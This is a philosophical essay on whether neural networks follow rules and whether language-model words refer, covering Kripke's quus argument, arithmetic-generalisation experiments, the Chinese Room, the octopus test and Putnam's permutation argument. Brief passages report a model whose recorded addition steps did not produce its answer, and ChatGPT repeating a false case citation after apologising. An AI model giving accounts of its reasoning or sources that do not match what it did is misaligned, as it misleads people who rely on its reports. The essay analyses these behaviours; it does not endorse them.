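She might appeal to a further rule for adding x and y, which is to count out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, combine them, and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant *quount*. Quounting a heap is the same as counting it, unless the heap was formed from two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case, the answer is 5. If she defines "count" by another rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too. If she claims to have reached a rule that nobody could misread, she has to explain what makes misreading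 it impossible.

### Machines that break down

Kripke argues that a calculator cannot settle which way of following a rule is right, even though it seems to add regardless of what anyone thinks. If "the machine" means its program, then it is a set of instructions, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too. If it means the physical object, there are two difficulties. The object is finite, so it will accept only so many numbers before it wears out, and infinitely many functions agree with everything it will ever do. It can also malfunction when wires melt or gears slip, and then it gives an answer that we call wrong.

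A gear follows the laws of physics whether it slips or turns, so those laws don't determine which is the fault. For Kripke, a malfunction is a departure from the program as the designer intended it. If the designer had wanted the gear to slip at that point, the machine would be working correctly. What counts as a malfunction therefore depends on something outside the machine's behaviour. This also applies to the earlier proofs that either the hardware has failed or the program does its job, because an engineer needs a specification of the hardware to say that it has failed.

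With a trained network, even the designer's intention is less specific, because nobody wrote the procedure in its weights. The developers chose examples and an objective. They can say they wanted the network to add, but they had no particular method of adding in mind that it could depart from.

### Four candidates for the missing fact

Philosophers have proposed several facts that might determine which rule is being followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) examines most of them in detail.

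One proposal is that a person means addition if she is *disposed* to give the sum when asked, so the fact that settles what she means is inside the system. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying. Dispositions also include bad habits. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and on this theory she has correctly computed some other function. Knowing what a person will say also doesn't answer the sceptic's question about what she should say.

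Defenders reply by appealing to idealised conditions. Simon Blackburn points out that a fragile glass would break on Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there, and in the same sense a person would give the sum for numbers she will never meet. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, whereas a person who could handle those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the potential to beat him now. Jared Warren restricts the theory to normal conditions, in which the person is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. But a clear-headed person who meant quus and answered 125 would be making a mistake. To exclude her, the definition of "normal" seems to need a clause saying that the person means addition, which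 is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Networks need less idealising than people because researchers can give a network longer sums and observe what it does. As the experiments below show, it is often disposed to get them wrong. A strict dispositional theory then implies that the network was never adding, even when all its answers to shorter sums were right.

Ruth Millikan uses biological function to explain what makes one rule the right one. In a 1990 paper she discusses male hoverflies, which turn to intercept passing females. Their turns fit a simple rule relating the female's apparent motion to the angle of the turn, but they also fit endless quus-like rules. Millikan says the fly is supposed to follow the simple rule because its ancestors' turns led to mating when they fitted that rule, which is why the mechanism survived. She explains what symbols are about in a similar way.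 Her account handles error well, since a fly can fail to do what its mechanism is for. On her account, the history of the fly's lineage determines which rule it follows, so two physically identical flies could be following different rules.

Training is a kind of selection as well. If developers train a network only on sums, it keeps its weights because they gave correct answers, and by that standard a wrong answer is a failure. But suppose that no sum in training had more than 15 digits. The network would have earned the same reward whether its rule was ordinary addition or addition only up to 15 digits. Millikan can reply that the limit doesn't help explain why the answers were right, so the training history favours ordinary addition. That is reasonable, though it relies on a preference for explanations without unnecessary conditions. The reply is weaker for a general language model, because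 pretraining rewards it for predicting what people wrote, including their wrong sums.

David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more *natural* than others, and that a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" than addition, since it does one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. Use depends partly on the speaker, but naturalness, which decides between the properties that fit, is a fact about the world outside the speaker. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "+" without inferring it from the structure of reality. On Lewis's view, a network that adds well enough counts as meaning addition. This doesn't guarantee that its next answer will be correct, because its architecture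 may not favour the continuation that is most natural in Lewis's sense.

Others hold that meaning addition is a *primitive* state, which nothing more basic explains. Kripke called this move "desperate" and the state "completely mysterious", because a finite mind would somehow contain the answer to every possible sum. Crispin Wright replies that ordinary intentions are like this. A landowner's intention to prosecute anyone who trespasses covers countless people he has never thought of, and nobody finds that strange. Boghossian is also sympathetic to primitive meaning for thoughts, but doesn't find it plausible for words. On this view, the fact about what someone means lies inside the thinker, though Boghossian argues that no physical description of the thinker would entail it. The view may be right about people, but it is of little use for judging a machine, because someone who knew every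 weight in a network would still not know whether it had such a state.

### Correction by other people

Kripke's solution, on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that there is no such fact about the individual. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. Suppose a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", the grocer counts out five, and the sale goes ahead. We say that both of them mean five by "five" because they agree in enough cases. If one of them began giving bizarre answers, we would stop saying so. Someone considered in isolation has only a feeling of confidence, like the diarist with "S", but among other people she can be wrong even when she feels confident.

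On this view, the standard lies outside the individual, in a community's practice of correction. Blackburn objects that a community faces the same problem as an individual. Its dispositions are finite too, so its shared habits also fit both addition and some quus-like function. It is also unclear why whatever seems right to a million people should be a standard of rightness if whatever seems right to one person can't be. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker add that rule-following depends on a regular practice, which one person could have. For example, a castaway can compare how he uses a sign today with the notes he made last year.

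Communal correction explains how people come to share a rule and how one of them can break it. It explains less well what makes the whole community right. In Kripke's example, other people's usage may well settle that "+" stands for addition, but it doesn't settle what a particular sum comes to, because everyone could make the same mistake in a long sum.

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, applies the communal view to language models by distinguishing *norm conformance* from *norm participation*. An image-captioning model trained to output "there is a tiger" for the right pictures conforms to a norm. A person who says the same thing can also be challenged. If a friend objects that tigers have stripes and this animal has spots, the speaker can back down, defend the claim, or ask who made that rule. Schlangen cites a finding that about half of attempts at speech by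 children between 12 and 18 months already led to such a repair.

Schlangen was writing about systems that developers trained for accuracy alone. Present-day chat models answer challenges, give reasons and withdraw statements, so the line is harder to draw from conversations. It still matters, because in the *Varghese* exchange ChatGPT's apology looked like the start of a repair, but ChatGPT then repeated the same false claim.

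### Networks that stop adding

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) turned the argument about quus into experiments. Addition suits this purpose because longer numbers make the problem bigger without changing the rule. They trained six small and medium-sized language models on 50,000 additions each, with numbers up to a fixed length, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

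They trained two versions of each model, a plain one that read and wrote numbers as ordinary text and one with extra help. The three smallest models got a separate number decoder that had access to the digits lined up in columns. The others got added numerical features and training that encouraged their internal states to represent things like carries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

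| Model and longest trained numbers | Version | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | plain | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | helped | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| OPT-125M, 6 digits | plain | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | helped | 100.0 | 59.0 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | plain | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| | helped | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | plain | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
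| | helped | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | plain | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | helped | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | plain | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| | helped | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

Explicitly marking which column each digit belonged to helped more on the longest sums. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B these markers, it got 34.2% of those sums right.

They also tested ten existing models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on *abstraction*, the ability to extract a general formula from one problem and use it on another. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to produce the formula (a − b − c)d and then apply its own formula to a problem about a laboratory selling ceramic blanks. Over 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second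 problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formula.

When the second problem used numbers of up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 59.3% to 2.3%. Their formulas for the first problem remained about as good as before. In a control test with the same labelled quantities but no formula, Qwen3-32B still got only 45.3% right, so its main difficulty was probably calculating with such large numbers, not the formula.

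In a further test, the prompt gave the rule for column addition: add the last two digits and the carry, write down the result, remove those digits, and repeat. The model had to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit ones, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. But only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit answers came with correct steps. Asked for 55900 + 40560, it recorded a zero as the result of every column and then gave the right answer, 96460. The recorded steps would have led to 100000, so the model did not get its answer by following them.

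These results describe open models from 2025 and earlier, well behind the best systems of late 2026. Barman and colleagues also turned off the Qwen models' longer "thinking" mode, and they acknowledge that tools might extend the range. A model that can run a calculator program doesn't need to do addition in its weights. Still, the experiments show that a perfect or near-perfect record can end just past the examples.

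### A different rule, or the same rule done badly

People get long sums wrong too, and we don't conclude that they mean quus by "plus". Barman and colleagues argue that a system with the right rule should get worse gradually as sums get longer, whereas these networks fail suddenly.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a system adds column by column and has the same small chance of a slip in each column. If it gets a share r of single columns right, it gets about rⁿ of n-digit sums right. The plain Llama-3.2-1B was right 94.4% of the time on sums of up to 15 digits, so at 16 or 17 digits it should still have been right about nine times in ten, but it was right once in a thousand. Occasional slips in a sound procedure can't account for that. Qwen3-32B's accuracy in the recipe test fell much more gradually. Its score of 90% at five digits predicts about 48% at 35, not far above the 39%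 it achieved. Yet its recorded steps were mostly wrong, so a gradual decline doesn't show that a system is following the rule it was given.

The sudden failures may also occur because longer sums contain longer numerals, and a network may be unable to keep track of digits in positions it never saw in training. Barman and colleagues say that their tests don't fully separate this from a failure to add. The column markers contain no information about carrying but still took Qwen3-0.6B from zero to 34.2%, so some of the plain model's trouble may have been in finding the columns. But the model with markers was trained separately, so it may have learned a way of adding that the plain one never had.

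Looking inside a network can help decide between such explanations. The clearest case is addition on a clock face, where numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, using fewer than a third of the possible sums, and it learned to do the rest. They worked out from its weights that it represents numbers as angles and combines them with the trigonometric formulas for adding angles. When they removed the components that did this, the network could no longer add.

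So researchers can sometimes identify the mechanism a model uses, which answers part of Kripke's challenge. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums on such a clock, and researchers can check them all, leaving the sceptic no untested numbers on which to base a rival function. Ordinary addition has infinitely many sums, so researchers can't check them all, but they could still learn a good deal from a known mechanism about how the model handles longer ones.

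Barman and colleagues cite research which found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics spread over many neurons, rather than one general algorithm. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal states, on Llama-3.2-1B. Without the extra numerical training, a probe recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. The training raised this to 84.8%, but the model still failed on longer sums.

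If a network contains only heuristics that work up to a certain length, it is misleading to say that it knows how to add but makes mistakes on long sums, because it has no general procedure for addition that could fail. Examining the network's internals can usefully establish this, but calling the long answers *wrong* also requires the premise that the network was supposed to add. Its outputs fit the rule "give the sum up to 15 digits, and after that whatever comes out" equally well. We call the long answers errors because people wanted the network to add, and nobody would want one that followed that other rule.

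### Who enforces correctness

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws a much stronger conclusion from Wittgenstein and Kripke. He argues that when a person and a language model exchange messages, only the person enforces standards of correctness and bears responsibility for acting on an output, and the output has no standing until someone takes it up. On his view, a conversation between models that no human reads would be a "signal-processing pipeline", whatever its effects. More capable models would not change this. He holds that following a rule requires a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and that no behavioural test can show that a system has such a position.

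The failing networks partly support Fenoglio, since people set the standard that made their long sums wrong. But his appeal to Kripke doesn't separate people from machines. Fenoglio says that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as correct, and Kripke's sceptic says the same about an isolated person. The difference has to come from people belonging to a practice. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in one, so his claim depends more on present social arrangements than his talk of a structural asymmetry suggests.

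Blackburn's objection to the communal view is more damaging. If a receiver's assessment made an output correct, *Varghese* would have been a real case for as long as Schwartz, the lawyer who received it, believed it was. Fenoglio can answer that Schwartz was only one member of a legal profession that, in practice, treats a clerk's records as more authoritative than a lawyer's impression. But the whole profession could also be mistaken. Even if the records had burned and every lawyer in the country had accepted the citation, the court would still never have decided the case. Lawyers' practices establish that citing a case means claiming that a court decided it, and lawyers and judges hold one another to that standard, but whether the claim is true depends on what the court did.

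## What connects a system's symbols to things in the world

Lawyers can hold one another to account for their citations because their word "court" stands for courts. ChatGPT had learned the word from text, without ever dealing with a court. *Reference* is the relation between an expression and the thing it picks out. A symbol's *grounding* is whatever connects it to the thing it stands for without relying on an outside interpreter. According to the reference claim, nothing inside a system fixes reference, but something outside it might.

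### The Chinese Room

John Searle gave the best-known argument in 1980. Suppose Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a detailed rule book. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes according to the rules, and hands back answers that make sense to Chinese speakers. He has done what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His premises are that programs work only on the form of symbols, that minds have thoughts about things, and that working on form alone cannot make symbols be about things.

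Critics usually deny the premise that form can never be enough. According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole arrangement of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and leave the room, so that he became the whole arrangement, and he still wouldn't know what the shapes mean. This doesn't quite refute the reply, because a person might carry out a process that understands Chinese without sharing its understanding. But nothing in the story gives us reason to think such a process exists.

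The *robot reply* to Searle's Chinese Room argument puts the room inside a robot's head, so that cameras supply the symbols and Searle's answers move the arms. *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) gives the usual response, that Searle can't read the symbols whether they arrive on paper or from sensors. That is true, but the symbols might still be about something even if Searle can't tell. The questions in the original story certainly are about something, since Chinese speakers wrote them. Similarly, a messenger can deliver a letter that makes false claims in a language he doesn't read. The Chinese Room is therefore better evidence about understanding than about reference, and judging whether an output is true requires only reference.

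### The dictionary and the octopus

Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* retells his example of a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Whenever it looks up a string of characters, it finds only more characters to look up. Harnad's premises are that definitions lead only to more symbols, and that symbols have a meaning of their own only if the system can connect them to things in some other way. He allowed that scholars have deciphered ancient languages from texts, but they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world.

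Harnad proposed tying some basic symbols to the sensory representations a system uses to recognise things, and defining the other symbols in terms of these. If "horse" and "stripes" are tied this way, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière object in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this connects one representation to another and leaves open what makes the sensory representation about horses. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network would have rich links between the word "football" and the sight and feel of kicking one, but it would still have dealt only with recordings. Adding a camera to a language model is therefore not enough to connect its symbols to things in the world.

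In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on neighbouring desert islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the islanders itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus has observed only the signals, which they call *form*, and they argue that nobody could learn meaning from form alone. They expect the octopus to be no help when an islander is attacked by a bear and begs for advice on fighting it off with some sticks.

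Gubelmann shows how the octopus could help after all. If it also listened for long enough to two other islanders who were experts at fending off bears with sticks and talked about nothing else, it could give excellent advice without ever having encountered a stick or a bear. Most people are familiar with sticks but could not give such advice. Good advice about bears requires information about bears, which text can contain, and language models now answer such questions well.

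Bender and Koller could still say that the octopus's words would be meaningless however good its advice. Gubelmann replies that this worry arises only for people who think of meaning as a mapping from words to things. If meaning consists in using words according to a community's norms, words don't need a separate link to things to be meaningful. That may be right about meaning in general, but the question of reference remains. Whether "the bear has gone" is true depends on where a particular animal is, so something has to make the words about that animal.

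### Words with a history

Other critics accept that words must connect to things but deny that form is all a language model gets. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases. In the first, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, a friend taking a logic class, texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the result.

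Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the case through *externalism*, the view that facts outside a speaker's mind determine what words refer to, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On Kripke's account, people give something a name and others pick the name up from them. A chain of use connects Luke's message to Peano in this way, but no such chain connects the ants to him.

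Putnam's examples extend the idea to ordinary nouns. He imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet they were talking about different liquids. For other words, speakers *defer* to experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

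A language model's training text consists of words with histories like these. If a model learns "Peano" from the sentence that Luke read, its outputs have a causal link to Peano much like Luke's. So the fact that a model has only seen text isn't enough to show that its words don't refer. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that the words do refer, because that depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

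The main difficulty is Kripke's requirement, quoted in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. In Kripke's example, a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this requirement. Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention must be slight, since small children refer to things without any ideas about reference. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention.

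### Selected to be accurate

Coelho Mollo and Millière start instead from theories of how brain states come to be about things. They set two conditions for grounding. A state must carry information about something through a causal connection, and evolution or learning must have selected it for carrying that information. For example, some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge is in view, and natural selection preserved them because they did so. Smoke carries information about fire, but nothing selected it for that purpose. As in Millikan's account of hoverflies, this history of selection makes error possible, because a neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed at its function.

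One view is that language models can meet the condition about information because people wrote the training text in response to the world. This connection is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have only learned about enriched uranium from others, but their statements are still about uranium.

Selection is harder to establish. Pretraining selects for predicting the next token, and success at that depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training, in which human raters rank a model's answers for truthfulness, among other things. If a state in the network survives this training because it helps produce correct answers about uranium, it has a function that concerns uranium. If it later contributes to a wrong answer, it has misrepresented the world. In a later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that pretraining alone may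 sometimes be enough in narrow domains, such as board games, where a network that predicts moves may come to track the board.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this extends a theory built for animals too far. A frog whose visual system responds reliably to flies can eat them, so the frog's own interactions with flies explain why the response evolved. A chatbot has no such interactions with the things it describes; instead, a rater reads its answer, compares it with her own beliefs and scores it. Cojocariu grants that the rater is connected to the world, but holds that the model is connected only through her.

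This identifies a real weakness, because if the raters share a false belief, training rewards the false answer just as it would a true one. The training record then fits both "give true answers" and "give answers that raters accept", much as a network's record can fit both addition and addition up to 15 digits. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply, much as Millikan could about addition, that truth helps explain why raters approved of the answers. This reply depends on the raters' knowledge of the subject, so it is weak for questions they could not judge.

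Cojocariu's other main example is less convincing. Settlers take an Earth-trained model to Mars, where it keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air. Its associations begin to change only once the settlers' own writing enters its training text. But a passenger who slept through the journey might make the same suggestion on waking, and nobody would conclude that his words referred to nothing. The model's problem is that it lacks *corrective control*, the ability to detect and repair a new error through live, sufficiently independent evidence.

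Some robots are now more like the frog. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and records of a robot's movements, so that some of their internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Cojocariu would still object that training on large batches of data differs from living through one encounter after another, as an animal does. It isn't clear why that difference should matter to reference, though it may well matter to experience.

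### Whether a speaker has to mean something

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models can't meet Kripke's condition. Their premises are that an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

To support the premise about speakers, they describe Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, although her listeners could easily find a reading that makes her words true. So her intention determines what "bat" meant. The intention need not have been conscious. Sita has separate concepts of the animal and the equipment, and her concept of the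 animal led her to speak.

Hattangadi and Schoubye then argue that a language model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the model's starting vector for the word. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer of the network revises a token's vector based on the words around it. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves can have a quite different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket, so a model might have something like Sita's two concepts. Hattangadi and Schoubye can still rely on a more general point, that any set of vectors has countless possible interpretations and the model has no intention that selects one.

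They also explain why the outputs are useful if they mean nothing. People give them an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. The reader can then learn something true from it. On this account, ChatGPT's answer about *Varghese* was, strictly speaking, neither true nor false, but the brief that the lawyers filed was false because people vouched for its words. A clerk would check the citation the same way whether or not ChatGPT's answer meant anything.

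Several externalists try to explain reference without the intention. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad, so the name may have no dominant source, or its dominant source may be a famous boxer even when the output concerns another Muhammad's credit score. Millière and Buckner report two other proposals. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that a name can keep its reference through mechanical repetition, without any intention.

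These proposals are more plausible for established words than for new ones. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and then make up a name for one of its parts, and no earlier speaker's use can explain what that name refers to. They suggest attributing intentions to a model if doing so best explains its behaviour, which Hattangadi and Schoubye would reject. The dispute depends on what an intention is, and experiments on language models are unlikely to settle that.

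### Getting round the problem

Floridi and colleagues hold that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. The people who wrote the training text had seen snow, grasped objects and answered to others for what they said. From their writing, a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts. Floridi and colleagues call this dependence on other people's experience a kind of parasitism. They think that images and search results are only more material that people have already made meaningful, so a model that uses them still hasn't solved the problem.

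Floridi and colleagues allow that a model's states may have some derivative relation to the world, through the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept nearly all of this, but they distinguish *how* a state came to be about uranium from *whether* it is about uranium. A word can still refer to something when its user depends on other people for its reference. Otherwise, most of what anyone says about ancient history would have no subject. Floridi and colleagues can reply that someone who knows uranium only from books has seen metal and felt heat, and can understand the books partly through those experiences, while a model trained only on text has no such experiences. This is a large difference between people and models, but externalists deny that reference requires such experiences, and the examples of Luke and the beech tree support them.

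### Different referents, same truths

Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. They think a model trained on this community's writing would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as a model trained on English. Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) helps explain how two such different languages could produce the same text. It shows how to change what words refer to while keeping every true sentence true.

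Suppose a world contains only three objects, the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. The Earth orbits the Sun, the Moon orbits the Earth, and we ignore any other motion. Now suppose the Earth takes the place of the Sun, the Moon takes the place of the Earth, and the Sun takes the place of the Moon. We then reinterpret the names and predicates by the same shift.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
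|---|---|---|
| "the Sun" | the Sun | the Earth |
| "the Earth" | the Earth | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | the Sun |
| "is a star" | true of the Sun | true of the Earth |
| "orbits" | Earth–Sun, Moon–Earth | Moon–Earth, Sun–Moon |

On the usual interpretation, "The Earth orbits the Sun" is true because the pair Earth–Sun is on the list for "orbits". On the shifted interpretation, the sentence is about the Moon and the Earth, and it is still true because Moon–Earth is on the new list. "The Sun orbits the Earth" is false on the usual interpretation. On the shifted one, it is about the Earth and the Moon, and it is still false because Earth–Moon is not on the new list.

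This works for every sentence. Write p(x) for the object that takes the place of x. The shifted list for "orbits" contains the pair p(a)–p(b) exactly when the usual list contains a–b, so simple sentences keep their truth values. Joining them with "and" or "not" changes nothing. Sentences about "something" or "everything" keep their truth values as well, because p reaches each of the three objects exactly once. Every name and predicate in the table now applies to different things. (A predicate that was true of all three objects, such as "is in space", would still be true of all three.)

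Putnam extended the argument to other possible situations. He gave "cat" and "mat" strange definitions under which "A cat is on a mat" is about cherries and trees, yet is true in exactly the situations where a cat is on a mat. So even someone who knew the truth value of every sentence in every possible situation could not deduce from that alone what the words refer to. A language model has much less information, since its training text contains only some of the sentences, and some of those are false.

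The argument also counts against the idea that a word's meaning is just its role among other words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest that language models can learn meaning from such roles, and note that "justice" has no obvious object to point to. This is plausible for words like "and", which don't refer to anything. But the shift preserves every logical relation among sentences about the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, so those relations can't determine what "the Sun" refers to.

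### "Just more theory"

Putnam rejected the natural reply that "the Sun" refers to the Sun because the Sun, and not the Earth, led people to use the word. He called this causal account of reference "just more theory", since it adds more sentences, which contain words such as "cause". The same method reinterprets "cause" too, so every sentence of the account comes out true about the wrong things.

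In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis explained what is wrong with this answer. Someone who proposes a causal account is claiming that the correct interpretation has to fit the actual causes, not just make the sentences of the account true. If a club requires its members to wear ties, a member can't comply by reinterpreting "tie" to mean whatever he has on. In the same way, an interpretation on which "the Sun" refers to the Earth doesn't fit the causes, however it interprets the word "cause".

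Lewis himself relied mainly on naturalness, as in his case for addition over quaddition. Being a star is more natural than taking a star's place in a shift. Putnam remained unconvinced that the world could single out one interpretation by itself. Lewis seems to have the stronger argument, because causes have their effects whether or not anyone has described them. But both the causes and the naturalness of a property lie outside the system's sentences. So the permutation argument supports the claim that nothing inside a text-trained model fixes what its words are about, but it gives no reason to think that the words refer to nothing. An externalist can also accept English*. Two models with identical weights would refer to different things because different communities wrote their training text, just as "water" refers to different substances on Earth and Twin Earth.

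The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or relations are like in themselves. Suppose all we know is that some relation links one object to a second and the second to a third. Any three objects will fit, such as a spoon, a hat and a violin, because the list of pairs spoon–hat and hat–violin is itself a relation with the required pattern. So if Russell were right, we would know nothing about the world except how many things it contains. Russell conceded the point. To claim more, he would have had to specify the relation, for example as *orbiting*, and that goes beyond structure.

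Newman's objection affects how we should interpret some findings about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which GPT-3, after seeing numerical codes for some colours, could work out the codes for others. Another experiment found simple mappings between the internal spaces of 12 models trained only on text and 14 trained only on images. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the geometry of the models partly mirrors that of the world, but they don't count this as grounding. Mappings of some kind are too easy to find, so a particular mapping must also have the right causes and history to count.

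### Matching without a dictionary

Researchers have since found that structure can do more than these objections might suggest. An *embedding model* turns a passage of text into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Separately trained models usually give the same passage unrelated vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that translates one model's vectors into another's without needing any passage encoded by both models.

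Jha and colleagues gave vec2vec one model's vectors for a million short passages and another model's vectors for a separate million. Vec2vec adjusts its translations to meet three goals as closely as possible: a vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started, vectors that were close together should stay close together, and a second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones. To test the result, they translated a vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the other space belonged to the same passage.

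Three of the five main models that Jha and colleagues tested grew out of the same network, BERT, and matched almost perfectly without any translation. In the other, more informative pairings, the nearest vector without translation was almost never the right one, whereas vec2vec found the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time. It did worse on unfamiliar material such as medical records, where one pairing succeeded 60% of the time and another only 1%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best attempt.

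These results don't conflict with Newman's objection, because vec2vec compares a specified relation, closeness between vectors, in both spaces. In the three-object world, suppose an astronomer finds a text in an unknown language and knows only which word means "orbits". In the text, A orbits B and C orbits A. She can look at the sky and work out that A is the Earth, B is the Sun and C is the Moon, since no other assignment fits. The structure is enough to identify what all three names refer to because she already knows the relation and can observe which objects stand in it. Putnam's shift is possible only because it also reinterprets "orbits".

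Researchers use vec2vec to translate one model's vectors into the space of a second model. They can put any sentence into the second model and see which vector comes out, so once they have translated an unknown vector, they can find out roughly what its text was about. Like Harnad's decipherers, they start with a language they can read. If we reinterpreted every English word by Putnam's method, the vectors in both spaces would stay the same and vec2vec would match them just as well. The experiment is good evidence that separately trained models arrive at similar structures, but not that the structure fixes what the text refers to.

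Matching words with images comes closer to recovering what words refer to, because cats help to cause photographs of cats. In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers took vectors for categories from language models and vectors for pictures of those categories from image models. Without using captions or known pairs, they looked for the pairing that best matched the distances among the category vectors to the distances among the picture vectors. For many small sets of categories they found a largely correct pairing, though they selected some of the sets because a match looked likely.

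This weakens Bender and Koller's argument that nobody could learn from form alone how words relate to things. Strictly speaking, their claim still holds, since the method needs pictures, but nobody has to point at a cat and say "cat". Text seems to contain enough information about how categories resemble one another for a program to find some of the right pictures on its own. People still decide to compare similarities in text with similarities in pictures, and they know that the pictures show cats because cameras took them.

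### Referring to something and being wrong about it

Even if the externalists are right and a language model's words do refer, that does little to verify what the model says. Luke's message is false because "Peano" refers to Peano, and it would have been true if the name had referred to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that a state with content must be capable of error and need not be accurate most of the time. Prey animals, for example, often react to predators that aren't there, since a false alarm harms them much less than a missed attack, but their alarm is still about predators.

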